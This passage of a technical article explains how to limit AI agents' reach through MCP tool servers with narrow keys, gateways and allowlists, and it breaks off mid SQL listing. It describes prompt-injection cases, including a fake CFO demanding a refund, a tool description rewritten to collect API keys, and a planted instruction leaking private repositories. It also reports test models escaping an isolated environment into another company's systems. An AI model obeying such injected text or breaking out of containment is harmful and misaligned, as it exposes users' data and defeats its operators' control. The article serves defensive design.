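# Limiting what AI agents can reach through tool servers: narrow API keys, separate evaluation credentials and domain allowlists

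## What can an AI agent reach through a tool server?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are named operations with arguments, such as "look up an order" with an order number. The model requests a tool, the program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and this repeats until the model returns a final answer. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines agentic computing as models acting on computer systems for people by calling tools repeatedly. Tools let a model do more than produce text, such as change a database or delete a file. The harm a bad step can do depends on which tools the model has and on the keys and network connections those tools use.

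Many of these tools are now offered through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026. MCP standardises how an agent finds and calls tools, but what those tools can reach depends largely on whoever deploys them. The deployer chooses which tools to switch on, which internet addresses the machine may contact, and what the API key permits. An API key is a secret string that a program presents to a service as proof of permission.

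For example, a three-person company runs a support agent with three MCP servers. The first files issues on a code host, where the company keeps its software repositories. The second reads orders from a database, and the third fetches suppliers' documentation from the web. Every night, the company also tests the same agent on 200 recorded support tickets.

### One call, from ticket to database

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that runs the model, stores the conversation and enforces security policy. A client is a component inside the host that connects to exactly one server, and a server is a program that offers tools. The support agent's host therefore contains three clients, one for each server.

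Suppose a customer writes to ask where order 4417 is. The client for the database server has already sent a `tools/list` request, and the server has replied with the name of each tool, a description and the arguments it takes. The host has put that list in front of the model. The call then runs like this:

1. The model reads the ticket and the tool descriptions and produces a structured request for the tool `get_order` with the argument 4417.
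2. The host hands the request to the database client, which sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message.
3. The server checks the argument, takes the database password from its own settings, connects to the database and runs a query.
4. The database checks the password and the permissions of the account, and returns the row.
5. The server wraps the row in a tool result, the client passes it back, and the host adds it to the text the model reads next.

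The server process uses the password to log in to the database and passes only the returned row to the model. No instruction can make the model print a password that never entered its context, but a badly written error message could put it there. The protection also fails if the agent has another tool that can read the server's settings file.

The database receives a valid password and a query, but no information about the customer or the ticket. Surapani and colleagues point out that the party choosing an action, the user who asked for it, the process holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different. In the order lookup, the model chooses the action, the customer asks for it, the MCP server holds the password and the database receives the query. If the database account can read every order, the database will return any order the model requests, regardless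 of who wrote the ticket.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself, and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. But three people cannot approve every order lookup, and presumably nobody is available to approve calls during the nightly run, so the company has to set any limits before the model makes its request.

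### Local and remote servers

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can run on the same machine as the agent or somewhere else. MCP's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client starts a local server as a subprocess and that the two exchange messages, one per line, over the server's standard input and output. The MCP documentation gives the example of the filesystem server that the Claude Desktop application launches. A remote server is an independent process that can serve many clients at once. Under MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client sends it each message as a separate HTTP request. The error-tracking company Sentry runs a remote server on its own platform.

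A tool server that runs locally can still change remote systems. For example, an issue-filing server on an employee's laptop can change repositories on the internet once it has a key to the code host.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *security best practices*, a local server runs with the same privileges as the client that started it. The document recommends starting the server in a sandbox with restricted access to files and the network. Without a sandbox, a local server can open any file its user can open, even if the only tool it offers is for reading orders. A bug or a malicious update could use that access. If the agent has a tool for reading files on that machine, it may also be able to read the password in the server's settings.

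A remote server keeps the password on another machine, where the agent's file tools can't reach it. But the server then has to verify who is calling, so the client needs its own credential, and MCP has separate authorization rules for this. The company now depends on both the client's credential for the server and the server's credential for the service behind it. Giving the client a narrow credential does little to limit the agent if the server uses an administrator's key for the service and offers everything that key allows.

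The current version of the protocol, which Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on 28 July, makes remote calls easier to restrict. Requests no longer depend on a session, and each carries the tool's name in an HTTP header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can allow or refuse a call without parsing its body. A server may also vary its list of tools according to the credential on the request, for example by offering only reading tools to a client with read-only permission.

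### Mistakes, injected instructions and the confused deputy

An agent can misuse its access without an attacker's involvement. The support agent may file a bug report in the wrong repository, or misread a ticket and look up someone else's order. Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, treat every tool visible to the model as authority it temporarily holds and could exercise because of a hallucinated plan or a single wrong step. They give the example of an email agent asked to summarise a message, a task that requires no tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. If those tools are visible anyway, only the model's own judgement prevents a bad plan from deleting a message.

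The same tools are open to prompt injection, in which text the agent reads makes it follow someone else's instructions. The support agent reads a lot of text by outsiders, in customers' tickets and on suppliers' web pages. That text reaches the model in the same stream as the company's own instructions, and Christodorescu and colleagues note that the source of an instruction is then hard to establish. They also explain that nobody can simply switch this weakness off, since picking up instructions along the way is part of what makes agents useful. A tool's description is itself an instruction from outside, and an agent summarising one issue may be right to follow a reference to another. Such cases differ from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

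Security engineers have long called the underlying problem the "confused deputy." In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a story he calls nearly true about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The operators gave the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could save statistics on how people used the language. The same directory held the billing file. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one of them entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing records were lost.

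The compiler's code was correct when it was written. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler running with authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and needed authority over things other than files. Hardy prefers to use capabilities, references that each identify a file and authorise writing to it. Users could then direct output only to files they could already write to.

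A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. (MCP's security guidance uses the term more narrowly, for a flaw in how certain proxy servers handle users' consent at sign-in.) The support agent fits this description closely. It serves both the company, whose password it uses to search the order database, and the customer, whose ticket tells it what to look for. A customer has no right to see a stranger's order, but if one asks for it, the database checks only the company's password. A fix in Hardy's spirit would have the server take the customer's identity from the ticketing system and search only that customer's orders. The model would still supply an order number, but it could no longer choose whose orders to search.

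Hardy changed how a program exercises its authority, whereas the older principle of least privilege reduces how much authority it has. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) set out this principle, under which each program and each user gets only the permissions the job requires. The main reason it gives, in a passage reprinted in Shostack + Friends' *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, is that the rule "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". The passage also covers deliberate misuse, but the main reason applies even without an attacker. That suits agents, because a model that deletes a repository does the same damage whether it misread a ticket or followed instructions on a hostile web page.

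Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and a reviewer can check the list against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent that a user first tells to comment on issue 745 and then to summarise it. Commenting requires write access to one text box and summarising requires no write access, but nobody knows which access the agent will need until the user types the request. They consider working out the right permissions for each new task an open research problem. The support agent is an easier case because its tasks resemble one another. Its owners can list in advance the few operations any ticket could require, and allow only those. Most small deployments with one narrow job are probably in the same position.

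### Counting what an agent can do

An agent's reach is everything it could do with its tools, credentials and network paths, whatever its owners mean it to do. An action is possible through a given server only if the server offers it as a tool, the credential permits it and a network path leads to the system concerned. Write T for the set of actions on offer, K for those the credential permits and N for those the network lets through. The reach through one server is then the overlap of all three:

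R = T ∩ K ∩ N

Removing an action from any one of the sets puts it out of the agent's reach. A team can therefore offer fewer tools if its code host won't issue a narrower key, or narrow the key if it relies on someone else's server and can't change the tools.

Suppose the company gave the issue-filing server a key that permits 12 operations, from reading an issue to deleting a repository, on all 30 of the company's repositories. That makes 12 × 30 = 360 pairs of an operation and a repository. The agent only needs to search issues and open new ones. If the server offers only those 2 operations as tools, 60 pairs remain, because the agent can still use both in every repository. Also limiting the key to the one repository that takes customers' bug reports leaves 2 pairs.

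All of this assumes that the agent can use the key only through the server. If the agent also has a shell, a tool that runs any command on the machine, and the shell can read a file containing the original key, the agent can send its own requests to the code host with that key. The server's short list of tools then no longer limits the agent. In the formula, T for a shell contains nearly everything, so only the key and the network still set a limit, and the count is 360 again.

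| Setup | Operations | Repositories | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original key, every operation offered as a tool | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Original key, two operations offered | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Key limited to one repository, two operations offered | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Shell, and the agent can read the original key | 12 | 30 | 360 |
| Shell, and the agent can read only the one-repository key | 12 | 1 | 12 |

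The last row shows why narrowing the key is worthwhile even when the list of tools is already short. If the agent has a shell, the short list no longer limits what it can reach, but the narrow key still restricts it to one repository. If the key also permitted only the two operations, the figure would stay at 2 even if the key leaked.

"Offered" must mean that a call to any other tool will fail. Iyer and Babu's defence hides risky tools until a trusted source has authorised their use, and they explicitly assume that the system will run only the visible tools. If an application leaves a tool out of the model's list but the server still answers calls to it, T does not change.

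Counting pairs also gives searching an issue the same weight as deleting a repository. Iyer and Babu's own measure assigns a weight of 0 to read-only tools, 1 to changes that someone can undo, and 4 to actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or move money. They say the exact value of 4 matters little, as long as one irreversible action counts for more than a short series of reversible ones. The ordering is the useful part for a small team, which may gain more from removing one deletion tool than from removing ten search tools.

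### What the servers allow together

An agent connected to several tool servers can do everything each server allows, and usually more, because it can carry information between them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) architecture is meant to stop a server from reading the whole conversation or seeing into another server. But the results of every call enter the model's context, and the model can copy anything there into the arguments of its next call. With three servers, information can move between six pairs of source and destination, and a fourth server raises that to twelve.

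In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warned that an agent can end up handing private data to an attacker if it has access to that data, reads text the attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside. The support agent meets all three conditions. It can read customers' names and addresses in the order database, and strangers write the tickets and web pages it reads. Less obviously, it can send data out by posting an issue in a public repository, which anyone can read, or by requesting a web page, which delivers whatever is in the address to the people who run the site. An injected instruction could make the agent read an order through one server and send it out through another, using only tools the company offered and keys that permitted each step.

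Cutting the code host down to 2 pairs does not prevent the leak if the one remaining repository is public. Restricting each server separately limits what the agent can read or change, but the leak depends on how the servers connect. Real attacks fit this pattern. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on deployed agents and recorded which security principles each one broke. They list a failure to control where information flowed in most of the attacks, and excessive privilege in some, including data leaks from Microsoft Copilot and the code editor Cursor.

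The Model Context Protocol suggests that client applications show users the inputs of a tool call before sending it, so that a person can catch data that shouldn't be sent. That can work when a programmer is watching, but an unattended support agent needs one of Willison's three ingredients removed. Two of them are hard to give up, because the agent cannot answer tickets without reading them and can hardly answer questions about orders without looking at orders. It is easier to limit where the agent can send data. The company can file its issues in a private repository and use a domain allowlist to let the web server contact only the suppliers' own sites. It could also give the documentation server to a separate agent that has no access to orders. The two agents would have to be kept apart, because if the agent with access to orders can send questions to the one with web access, customers'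 data could still leak.

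## Can a prompt limit which tools an agent uses, or must something outside the model check each call?

The easiest way to keep an agent away from a tool is to forbid its use in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company puts before every task. The support agent's prompt could say that the agent may search issues and open new ones but must never delete a repository. The model might not obey that rule, but a program outside the model can block the forbidden call whatever the model decides.

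### Forbidding tools in the prompt

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) tested both approaches on a registry of 507 tools for services such as Stripe, GitHub and Slack. Each tool was labeled with its domain, such as payments or analytics. Uppala gave an agent a role in one domain and wrote 200 tasks to get it to use a tool from another. Some tasks named the forbidden operation and some only implied it. Others claimed special authority, or opened with a harmless request before making the forbidden one. The model saw 71 to 182 tools per task, and Uppala counted how often it picked a forbidden one.

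Each model did the tasks three times, first with no guidance about which tools it could use. The second time, the system prompt listed the permitted tools by name and forbade all others. The third time, a proxy between the agent and the tools removed the forbidden ones from the list of available tools before the model saw it.

| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy removes forbidden tools |
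|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

Without guidance, the models had not been told which tools were forbidden, so those failures are not evidence of disobedience. Listing the permitted tools in the prompt cut Llama's failures from 132 tasks to 8, but Qwen still failed 74. Haiku did worst on tasks in which someone claimed authority. In one, a person claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override its access controls and issue an urgent $5,000 refund, and Haiku picked Stripe's refund tool. Even with the list in its prompt, Haiku picked a forbidden tool in 22% of the tasks involving such claims.

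The test probably understates how well prompts work in practice. Qwen and Llama are small models that anyone can download, and Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller ones. Uppala tried only one wording of the prompt and required the models to call a tool on every task. A follow-up experiment used different requests and let the models decline to call a tool. It included 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. When only the prompt restricted them, Haiku made no call on 99 of these, Qwen on 35 and Llama on 13. A prompt can evidently work well if the model follows instructions closely and is free to refuse.

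But a low failure rate offers little protection if an outsider can keep trying, and anyone can send the support agent 50 tickets. If each attempt succeeded independently 4% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be 1 − 0.96^50, or about 87%.

The proxy's 0% was guaranteed, because the proxy never showed the model a forbidden tool and Uppala counted which tool the model picked. Uppala acknowledges this and calls the result a property of the design. The result holds for any model, but only if the tools are labelled correctly and the proxy has no bugs, and the experiment measured neither. A more demanding test would send forbidden calls straight to the enforcing program. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes such a test for another system. The test inserts a benchmark's attack call into the agent's run after the first legitimate call, as if an attacker fully controlled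 the model.

Filtering added little delay. On a single machine, the proxy took a median of 1.5 milliseconds to process a request for the tool list, and 95% of requests took under about 2.5 milliseconds. The effect on 140 legitimate requests varied by model. Llama's success rate was 78% with the prompt and 82% with the proxy, while Qwen's fell from 61% to 49%. The proxy refused no legitimate calls, so Uppala attributes such differences to the change in which tools the models could see.

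### Where prompts and automatic review help

Stronger evidence that prompts can limit agents comes from a more capable system. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into another company's systems. For its technical report on the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. It then ran the models with the system prompt of Codex, its coding product, and with Codex's harness, the program that runs the model and its tools. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the rate to less than 1% of what it was with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses in research.

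That is a much larger effect than Uppala found, but OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the prompt may not account for all of it. The figure is also a ratio, so the remaining risk depends on the original rate. The two prompts also set different kinds of rules. OpenAI's encourages a model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions, which its training presumably encourages too. Uppala's allowed refunds for one agent and forbade them for another, which is an arbitrary boundary, like most of a small company's rules.

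OpenAI also tested "auto-review", in which a second model reads any tool call that needs elevated permissions before it runs. The reviewer can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. A later test on runs from the incident found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Because the reviewer is separate from the agent, a misbehaving agent cannot just skip the check. But the reviewer is still a model reading text that an attacker may have influenced, and it would have missed some dangerous actions. The company would also need to know how many harmless calls the reviewer stops before relying on it.

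OpenAI's own repairs went beyond prompts to include tighter network isolation and separate virtual machines for risky code. Combining a good prompt with an outside check seems right for the support agent too. The prompt reduces the number of bad calls the agent attempts, and the check limits what the remaining ones can do.

### How often people approve what they are shown

The outside check could also be a person. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. This rate may not reflect carelessness, because careful users would also approve 93% of prompts if that share of the requests were sensible. A better measure would be how often people approve harmful requests, which the 93% figure doesn't show.

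Users are still likely to approve calls carelessly. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* names overly trusting users, who approve destructive actions without checking them, as the main risk of having a person confirm each step. The number of approval prompts makes this worse. If the support agent made three calls per ticket, its nightly run would produce 600 prompts. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 everyday agent tasks, of which 44 took at least three tool calls and 26 at least five. Approving each call properly means checking values the user never specified, such as a balance the agent looked up halfway through. Sharma and colleagues say that users cannot practically do this and therefore switch on automatic approval.

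People may do better with fewer and larger decisions. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes rules for each task and needs approval only when a change would let the agent do more than before. Only 6% of rule changes did. When a person reviewed the starting rules and every such expansion, none of the attacks in the test succeeded. In ordinary use the number of decisions would probably stay small, but some attacks may succeed, because reviewers in a security experiment are presumably more alert than someone working through a queue of tickets.

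### How a gateway checks a call

Uppala's proxy is a simple gateway between the agent and its tools. A fuller one for the support agent would check each call against a written policy, like this:

1. The agent's client asks a server for its tools. The gateway fetches the full list and passes on only the tools that the policy names for this agent.
2. The model requests a tool. The gateway checks the name against the policy again.
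3. The gateway compares the arguments with the rule for that tool, such as which repository the agent may file issues in.
4. If every check passes, the gateway forwards the call. Otherwise it returns an error that explains the refusal, so that the agent can try something else or hand the ticket to a person.

Filtering the list can make a big difference by itself. Parkinson and colleagues count about 40 tools that GitHub's MCP server offers to an agent with a broad token, 16 of which can write. The support agent would see two. A shorter list also saves text, since Uppala estimates that naming the permitted tools in the prompt would take about 25,000 tokens per request for a registry of 500 tools. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

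The second check is necessary because a model can request a tool that was never on its list. It may invent the name, or copy it from an injected instruction.

Checking a call's arguments gives finer control than checking only which tool it uses. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, point out that a permission to send mail does not specify which mail. Iyer and Babu likewise note that hiding risky tools does not prevent bad arguments to a permitted tool. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence in which a model selects the tools for a task and the system removes the rest. That defence stopped fewer attacks and completed fewer legitimate tasks. They attribute this to its ignoring arguments, since removing a tool can make the task impossible and keeping it lets an attacker use it in any way.

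Checking a tool call's arguments takes more work than checking the tool's name, because the gateway generally has to read the request body as well as the header, and someone has to decide which values to allow.

A gateway should refuse any call that no rule allows, as Progent does. It should also refuse calls when the policy check breaks down. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) describes a service that sends each request to a separate policy program and refuses it if the response is missing or malformed. If a gateway lets calls through when its policy program crashes, it offers no protection during that time, and an attacker might be able to cause such a crash deliberately.

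All this assumes that every call passes through the gateway. Shi and colleagues warn that Progent, when run as a proxy, cannot cover tools built into the agent that bypass MCP. The company has to disable or separately restrict any built-in browser or shell.

### Tools that change after approval

A server's tools can change after a company approves them. Google Cloud warns that even trusted MCP servers can silently add tools, which gives an agent new capabilities without anyone's approval. It recommends listing the permitted tools by name and reviewing the list from time to time.

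A wildcard in the policy removes that protection. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) defines exactly what a wildcard covers. Each permission combines an action with a path to a resource, such as reading the calendar for 15 October 2026. When the agent makes a call, the system works out which resources the call needs, subtracts what each granted permission covers, and allows the call only if nothing is left. A question mark in a path is a wildcard that stands for every possible value. Permission to read January in any year therefore covers January of next year, even though nobody has entered an appointment there yet.

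A rule that automatically covers later additions may suit the owner of a calendar, but it is riskier in a list of tools. If the policy permits every tool on the code-host server, or every tool whose name begins with `issue_`, it will also permit an `issue_delete_all` tool that the server's developer adds next month. If the policy instead lists each permitted tool by its full name, the new tool stays blocked until someone adds it to the list.

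Some gateways sort tools by whether they only read data. MCP lets a server mark a tool as read-only, but the mark is only the server's claim, and under the protocol clients should not trust it unless they trust the server. A developer could, by mistake or maliciously, mark a tool that deletes records as read-only. Iyer and Babu label risk by what a tool does instead of what it is called. In their test, two people labelled each tool, and the higher risk label was used where they disagreed. A team with three servers can do the same in an afternoon, and give each tool's credential read-only access so that a wrong label matters less.

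A server can also change a tool without changing its name, for example by rewriting its description. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes malicious servers that hide instructions in tool descriptions, and the model may follow them as if they came from the developer. *AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2025) gives the example of a weather tool that behaves normally until its third use, when its description changes to tell the agent to read a configuration file and collect API keys. A gateway can catch this by keeping a copy of each approved description and blocking the tool if the text changes.

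Such a comparison won't catch a change in a tool's code if the description stays the same. Wei and Xiong therefore want someone to recheck the rules whenever a tool's version changes. The company can install a fixed version of a local server and update it deliberately, but it has to rely on the operator of a remote one.

Bühler and colleagues limit the damage from changed code by restricting the server. Their system, AgentBound, runs each server in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine. A short file called a manifest lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files or using the network, and the user approves the specific folders and addresses. The container blocks everything else. It blocked requests that a maps server had begun sending to an unapproved address, and it added an average of 0.6 milliseconds or less per operation.

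AgentBound failed to stop an SQL injection, which inserts malicious commands into a database query, because the server was allowed to use the database. It also missed an attack that altered the arguments of a permitted call. A gateway that checks arguments might catch the altered call, but it would not detect a server secretly reading files. The company could use both limits to cover these different failures.

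### Fixed rules and rules written for each task

All of these checks depend on someone writing good rules. If the rules are too loose, the agent keeps power it doesn't need, and if they are too tight, it can't do its job. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair of failures as excessive and insufficient agency. Tests of security systems tend to focus on the attacks stopped, but false denials, where the system refuses legitimate calls, matter as much to a small company, because somebody will eventually switch off a gateway that keeps refusing ordinary order lookups.

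Writing coarse fixed rules by hand is fairly quick. Two members of the AgentBound team wrote permission manifests for 48 servers in eight hours each, or about 20 minutes per server. A language model's drafts matched the handwritten versions on 787 of 816 yes-or-no decisions about what a server needed. In most of the 29 disagreements, the draft left out a needed permission, which would have caused false denials.

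Bühler and colleagues also sent drafts to the developers of 96 servers and report an accuracy of 80.9% from the replies. Their percentages correspond to 17 developers accepting a draft and 4 rejecting it, while about three quarters never answered. The figure is encouraging but based on very few developers.

Fixed rules are harder to write for an agent with varied work. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy broad enough for every task is too loose to stop attacks, while one tailored to a single task is too restrictive for the next. In Progent, a language model therefore writes the rules from the user's request. Suppose a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding the tools for that, which requires approval because it lets the agent do more. Once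 the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model narrows the rule to that recipient, and that change takes effect automatically.

When the rule-writing model proposes a change, a separate program uses formal logic to determine whether it lets the agent do more, so misleading the model cannot get an expansion classified as harmless. If an email contains an instruction to forward everything to a stranger, the model might well propose adding the mail tool. The program would classify that change as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

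On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents facing injected instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on another benchmark, ASB, from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these runs the agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the system approved every expansion automatically, which Shi and colleagues chose as a worst case. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without any defence, and Progent cut that to 0.5%, so the rules still helped when the model itself resisted more attacks.

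*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's firm guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could lead the system to loosen its own rules. The approval step answers the second objection only if somebody reviews the expansions, not if they approve them without reading them or the company makes approval automatic.

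Sharma, Jiang and colleagues go further and authorise exact calls. Their system, PAuth, sends the user's request to every server involved, and each server uses a language model to translate the request into the calls it should accept. If the user asks to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account, Chase should accept one transfer of that amount to Citi. Citi signs the balance it returns so that the agent cannot alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 and rejects one of $101, which an ordinary permission to make transfers would allow.

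PAuth stopped all 634 calls that deviated from the user's task, roughly as expected from a system that compares every value exactly. When requests spelled out every detail, all 100 legitimate tasks ran without interruption. With the original wording, 71 did, and the other 29 needed the user to confirm something because the request left out a value or pointed to a file that contained it. Real requests are often vague, so 71 is probably closer to what users would experience. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 for each server, so 200 tickets a night across three servers would cost between $1.20 and $22.80.

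Deriving permissions from the task has a more basic problem for the support agent. PAuth and Progent treat the user's request as the source of authority, which makes sense when people ask an agent to spend their own money. But the support agent searches orders on the company's authority, not the customer's. If a customer asks for a stranger's order, rules derived faithfully from that request would permit the lookup. Surapani and colleagues separate the user from the operator because an operator may expose tools that a particular user has no right to use. The company's rules have to come first, and rules derived from the ticket can only narrow what those rules allow.

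Parkinson and colleagues propose a middle course, in which the agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can take out short leases on others, within outer limits fixed by the owner. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time, and more powerful permissions use more of it. Their example weights are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.

They also set a ceiling on combinations. An agent may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to change things or send them out. The price of borrowing rises as a session approaches this limit. If φ is the share of the three that the session already has, the price is multiplied by

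s = 1 / (1 − φ)

The multiplier is 1.5 once the agent has received one of the three permissions and 3 once it has received two. The system refuses to grant the third. Giving back a permission does not reset the count, because what the agent has read stays in its context.

Under this rule, a support agent that had read a ticket and looked up an order could not then file an issue, even in a private repository. That would prevent a leak but also block part of the agent's job. The company could file bug reports from a separate session that has no access to orders. Parkinson and colleagues present the scheme as a proposal and leave open how well it works in practice.

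| System | What the rules cover | Who writes them | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBound | Files, settings and network addresses a server may use | The server's developer, from a model's draft; the user approves specifics | Malicious servers: blocked attacks that broke the policy, missed those within it |
| AC4A | Resources and actions a call may touch | The application maps its calls to resources; the user grants permissions | Two case studies: a game and a flight booking |
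| Progent | Tool names and arguments | A model, from the task; people can add general rules | Successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and from 70.3% to 3.9% |
| PAuth | Exact calls and values | A model at each server, from the task | Stopped 634 of 634 off-task calls; 29 of 100 tasks as first worded needed confirmation |
| Elastic least privilege | Permissions held over time and in combination | The owner sets the limits; the agent borrows within them | No experiments yet |

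Wei and Xiong compared 55 recent systems against the parts they think a full access-control model needs, and found that none had every part, so a small team will have to combine several simple controls. Many teams may not have started. In *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of how developers handle the risks of agents, 9 of the 35 participants had put access controls on their agents' data and tools, and 8 limited which tools agents could use or how they could use them.

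### One rule for the support agent

The support agent does one narrow job, so fixed rules suit it, provided they can take account of who sent each ticket. The rule for order lookups could read:

```
default: refuse

allow get_order(order_id)
  when order_id is in customer_orders
```

Before the model reads the ticket, the company's own code gets the sender's account from the ticketing system and fills `customer_orders` with that customer's order numbers. The model never changes this list, so nothing written in a ticket can add to it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* recommends the same arrangement in general terms, with each call carrying the original user's identity to the policy check that approves it.

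If the customer who placed order 4417 asks where it is, the gateway finds the number on the list and forwards the call. If the same customer asks about order 4418, which belongs to someone else, the gateway blocks the call, regardless of the reason given in the ticket. It also blocks the call if the sender has no account, since the list is then empty. The rule protects customers about as well as changing the database server would, and it works even if someone else maintains that server.

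The rule is only as reliable as the company's knowledge of who sent the ticket. A customer who has logged in is fairly easy to identify, but the sender's address on an email is easy to forge. The rule will also deny some legitimate requests, because some people order with one address and write from another, and others ask about a gift that a relative bought. The agent should pass these tickets to a person instead of asking the customer for more details and trying again.

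The company can estimate how often this happens from its 200 recorded tickets. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) measures false alarms in runs without an attack as the share of calls flagged and the share of tasks with at least one call blocked. The second measure is more useful here because a single refused lookup can leave a customer without an answer.

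A rule this simple doesn't suit every tool. For filing issues, the gateway can restrict agents to one repository and one issue per ticket, but it has to count issues across all agents working on the ticket, since two agents with a limit of one each could file two. A simple comparison can't detect whether the free text of an issue contains a customer's address, so the company still needs a private repository. It also needs a narrow key, so that a mistake in the gateway's rules doesn't give agents access to everything the service offers.

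## How is an API key cut down to what one tool needs?

A gateway can block only the calls that pass through it, but a key's limits apply wherever the key is used because the service it gives access to checks them on every request. In its guidance on connecting agents to its cloud through MCP, AWS tells developers to ask both what an agent's job requires and how much damage the agent could do with its permissions outside that job.

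### Six ways to narrow a key

A company can limit which actions a credential allows, what it applies to, how long it lasts, where it works, who can use it and how much they can do with it.

| Limit | Example for the support agent | Services that usually offer it |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Write issues but not delete repositories | Code hosts, databases, clouds, payment services |
| Resource | Only the repository for customers' bug reports | Code hosts, databases, clouds |
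| Lifetime | One hour | Clouds, code hosts, sign-in systems that issue tokens |
| Accepting service, or audience | A token that only the order server accepts | Sign-in systems that issue tokens |
| Calling address | Only the company's own server | Payment services, databases, clouds |
| Rate or spending | At most 10 refunds a day | Payment services; elsewhere the company often has to count calls itself |

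An API key rarely needs an audience limit, because it usually works with only one provider. The limit matters more for tokens used under MCP's authorization rules, because several servers may accept tokens from the same sign-in system.

Restricting a key to certain calling addresses stops a thief who copies it to another machine, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing the key, because the agent's calls come from an allowed address. Restricting the key's operations and resources limits what either one can do with it.

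### A code-host token for one repository

GitHub users can create personal access tokens, which programs present in place of a password. The older "classic" tokens have broad scopes. A classic token with the `repo` scope gives access to about 40 tools on GitHub's MCP server, and Parkinson and colleagues note that it works in every repository the user can access. They cite a reported attack in which an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. A newer "fine-grained" token limited to reading the repository the agent was working on would have prevented the attack.

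GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* explains how to create one. The company would name itself as the resource owner, select the repository for bug reports, grant write access to issues and choose an expiry date. Write access includes read access, so the agent could also search for existing reports.

| | Classic token with `repo` scope | Fine-grained token for the support agent |
|---|---|---|
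| Repositories | Every one the user can access | One, plus read-only access to public ones |
| Operations | About 40 tools usable, 16 of which can write | Reading and writing issues, reading basic repository details |
| Expiry | Optional | Optional, unless the organisation sets a maximum |

The new token still allows more than the agent's job requires. GitHub offers only read and write levels for issues, so a token that can open an issue can also edit or close someone else's. Every fine-grained token can also read all public repositories on GitHub, where a stranger could leave instructions for the agent. The gateway has to block both kinds of access by permitting only two tools and one repository.

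Fine-grained tokens can't do everything classic ones can. For example, they don't work with GitHub's package registry, and developers can't use them to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members. A developer who needs one of these features may be tempted to go back to a classic token, which would again give the tool access to every repository the developer can reach.

GitHub's own MCP server reads the scopes of a classic token and hides the tools the token can't use (GitHub, 2026). With a narrower, fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects the calls the token doesn't permit. The support agent would therefore see dozens of tools that fail when called, unless the gateway filters the list.

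### A database role that can read one view

The order server needs a database login that can look up orders and do nothing else. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, an administrator can create a view, which is a stored query that programs can read like a table, and a role that can read only that view:

```sql
CREATE SCHEMA support;

CREATE VIEW support.order_status AS
  SELECT order_id, customer_id, status, shipped_on
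  FROM public.orders;

CREATE ROLE support_agent LOGIN;

GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA support TO support_agent;
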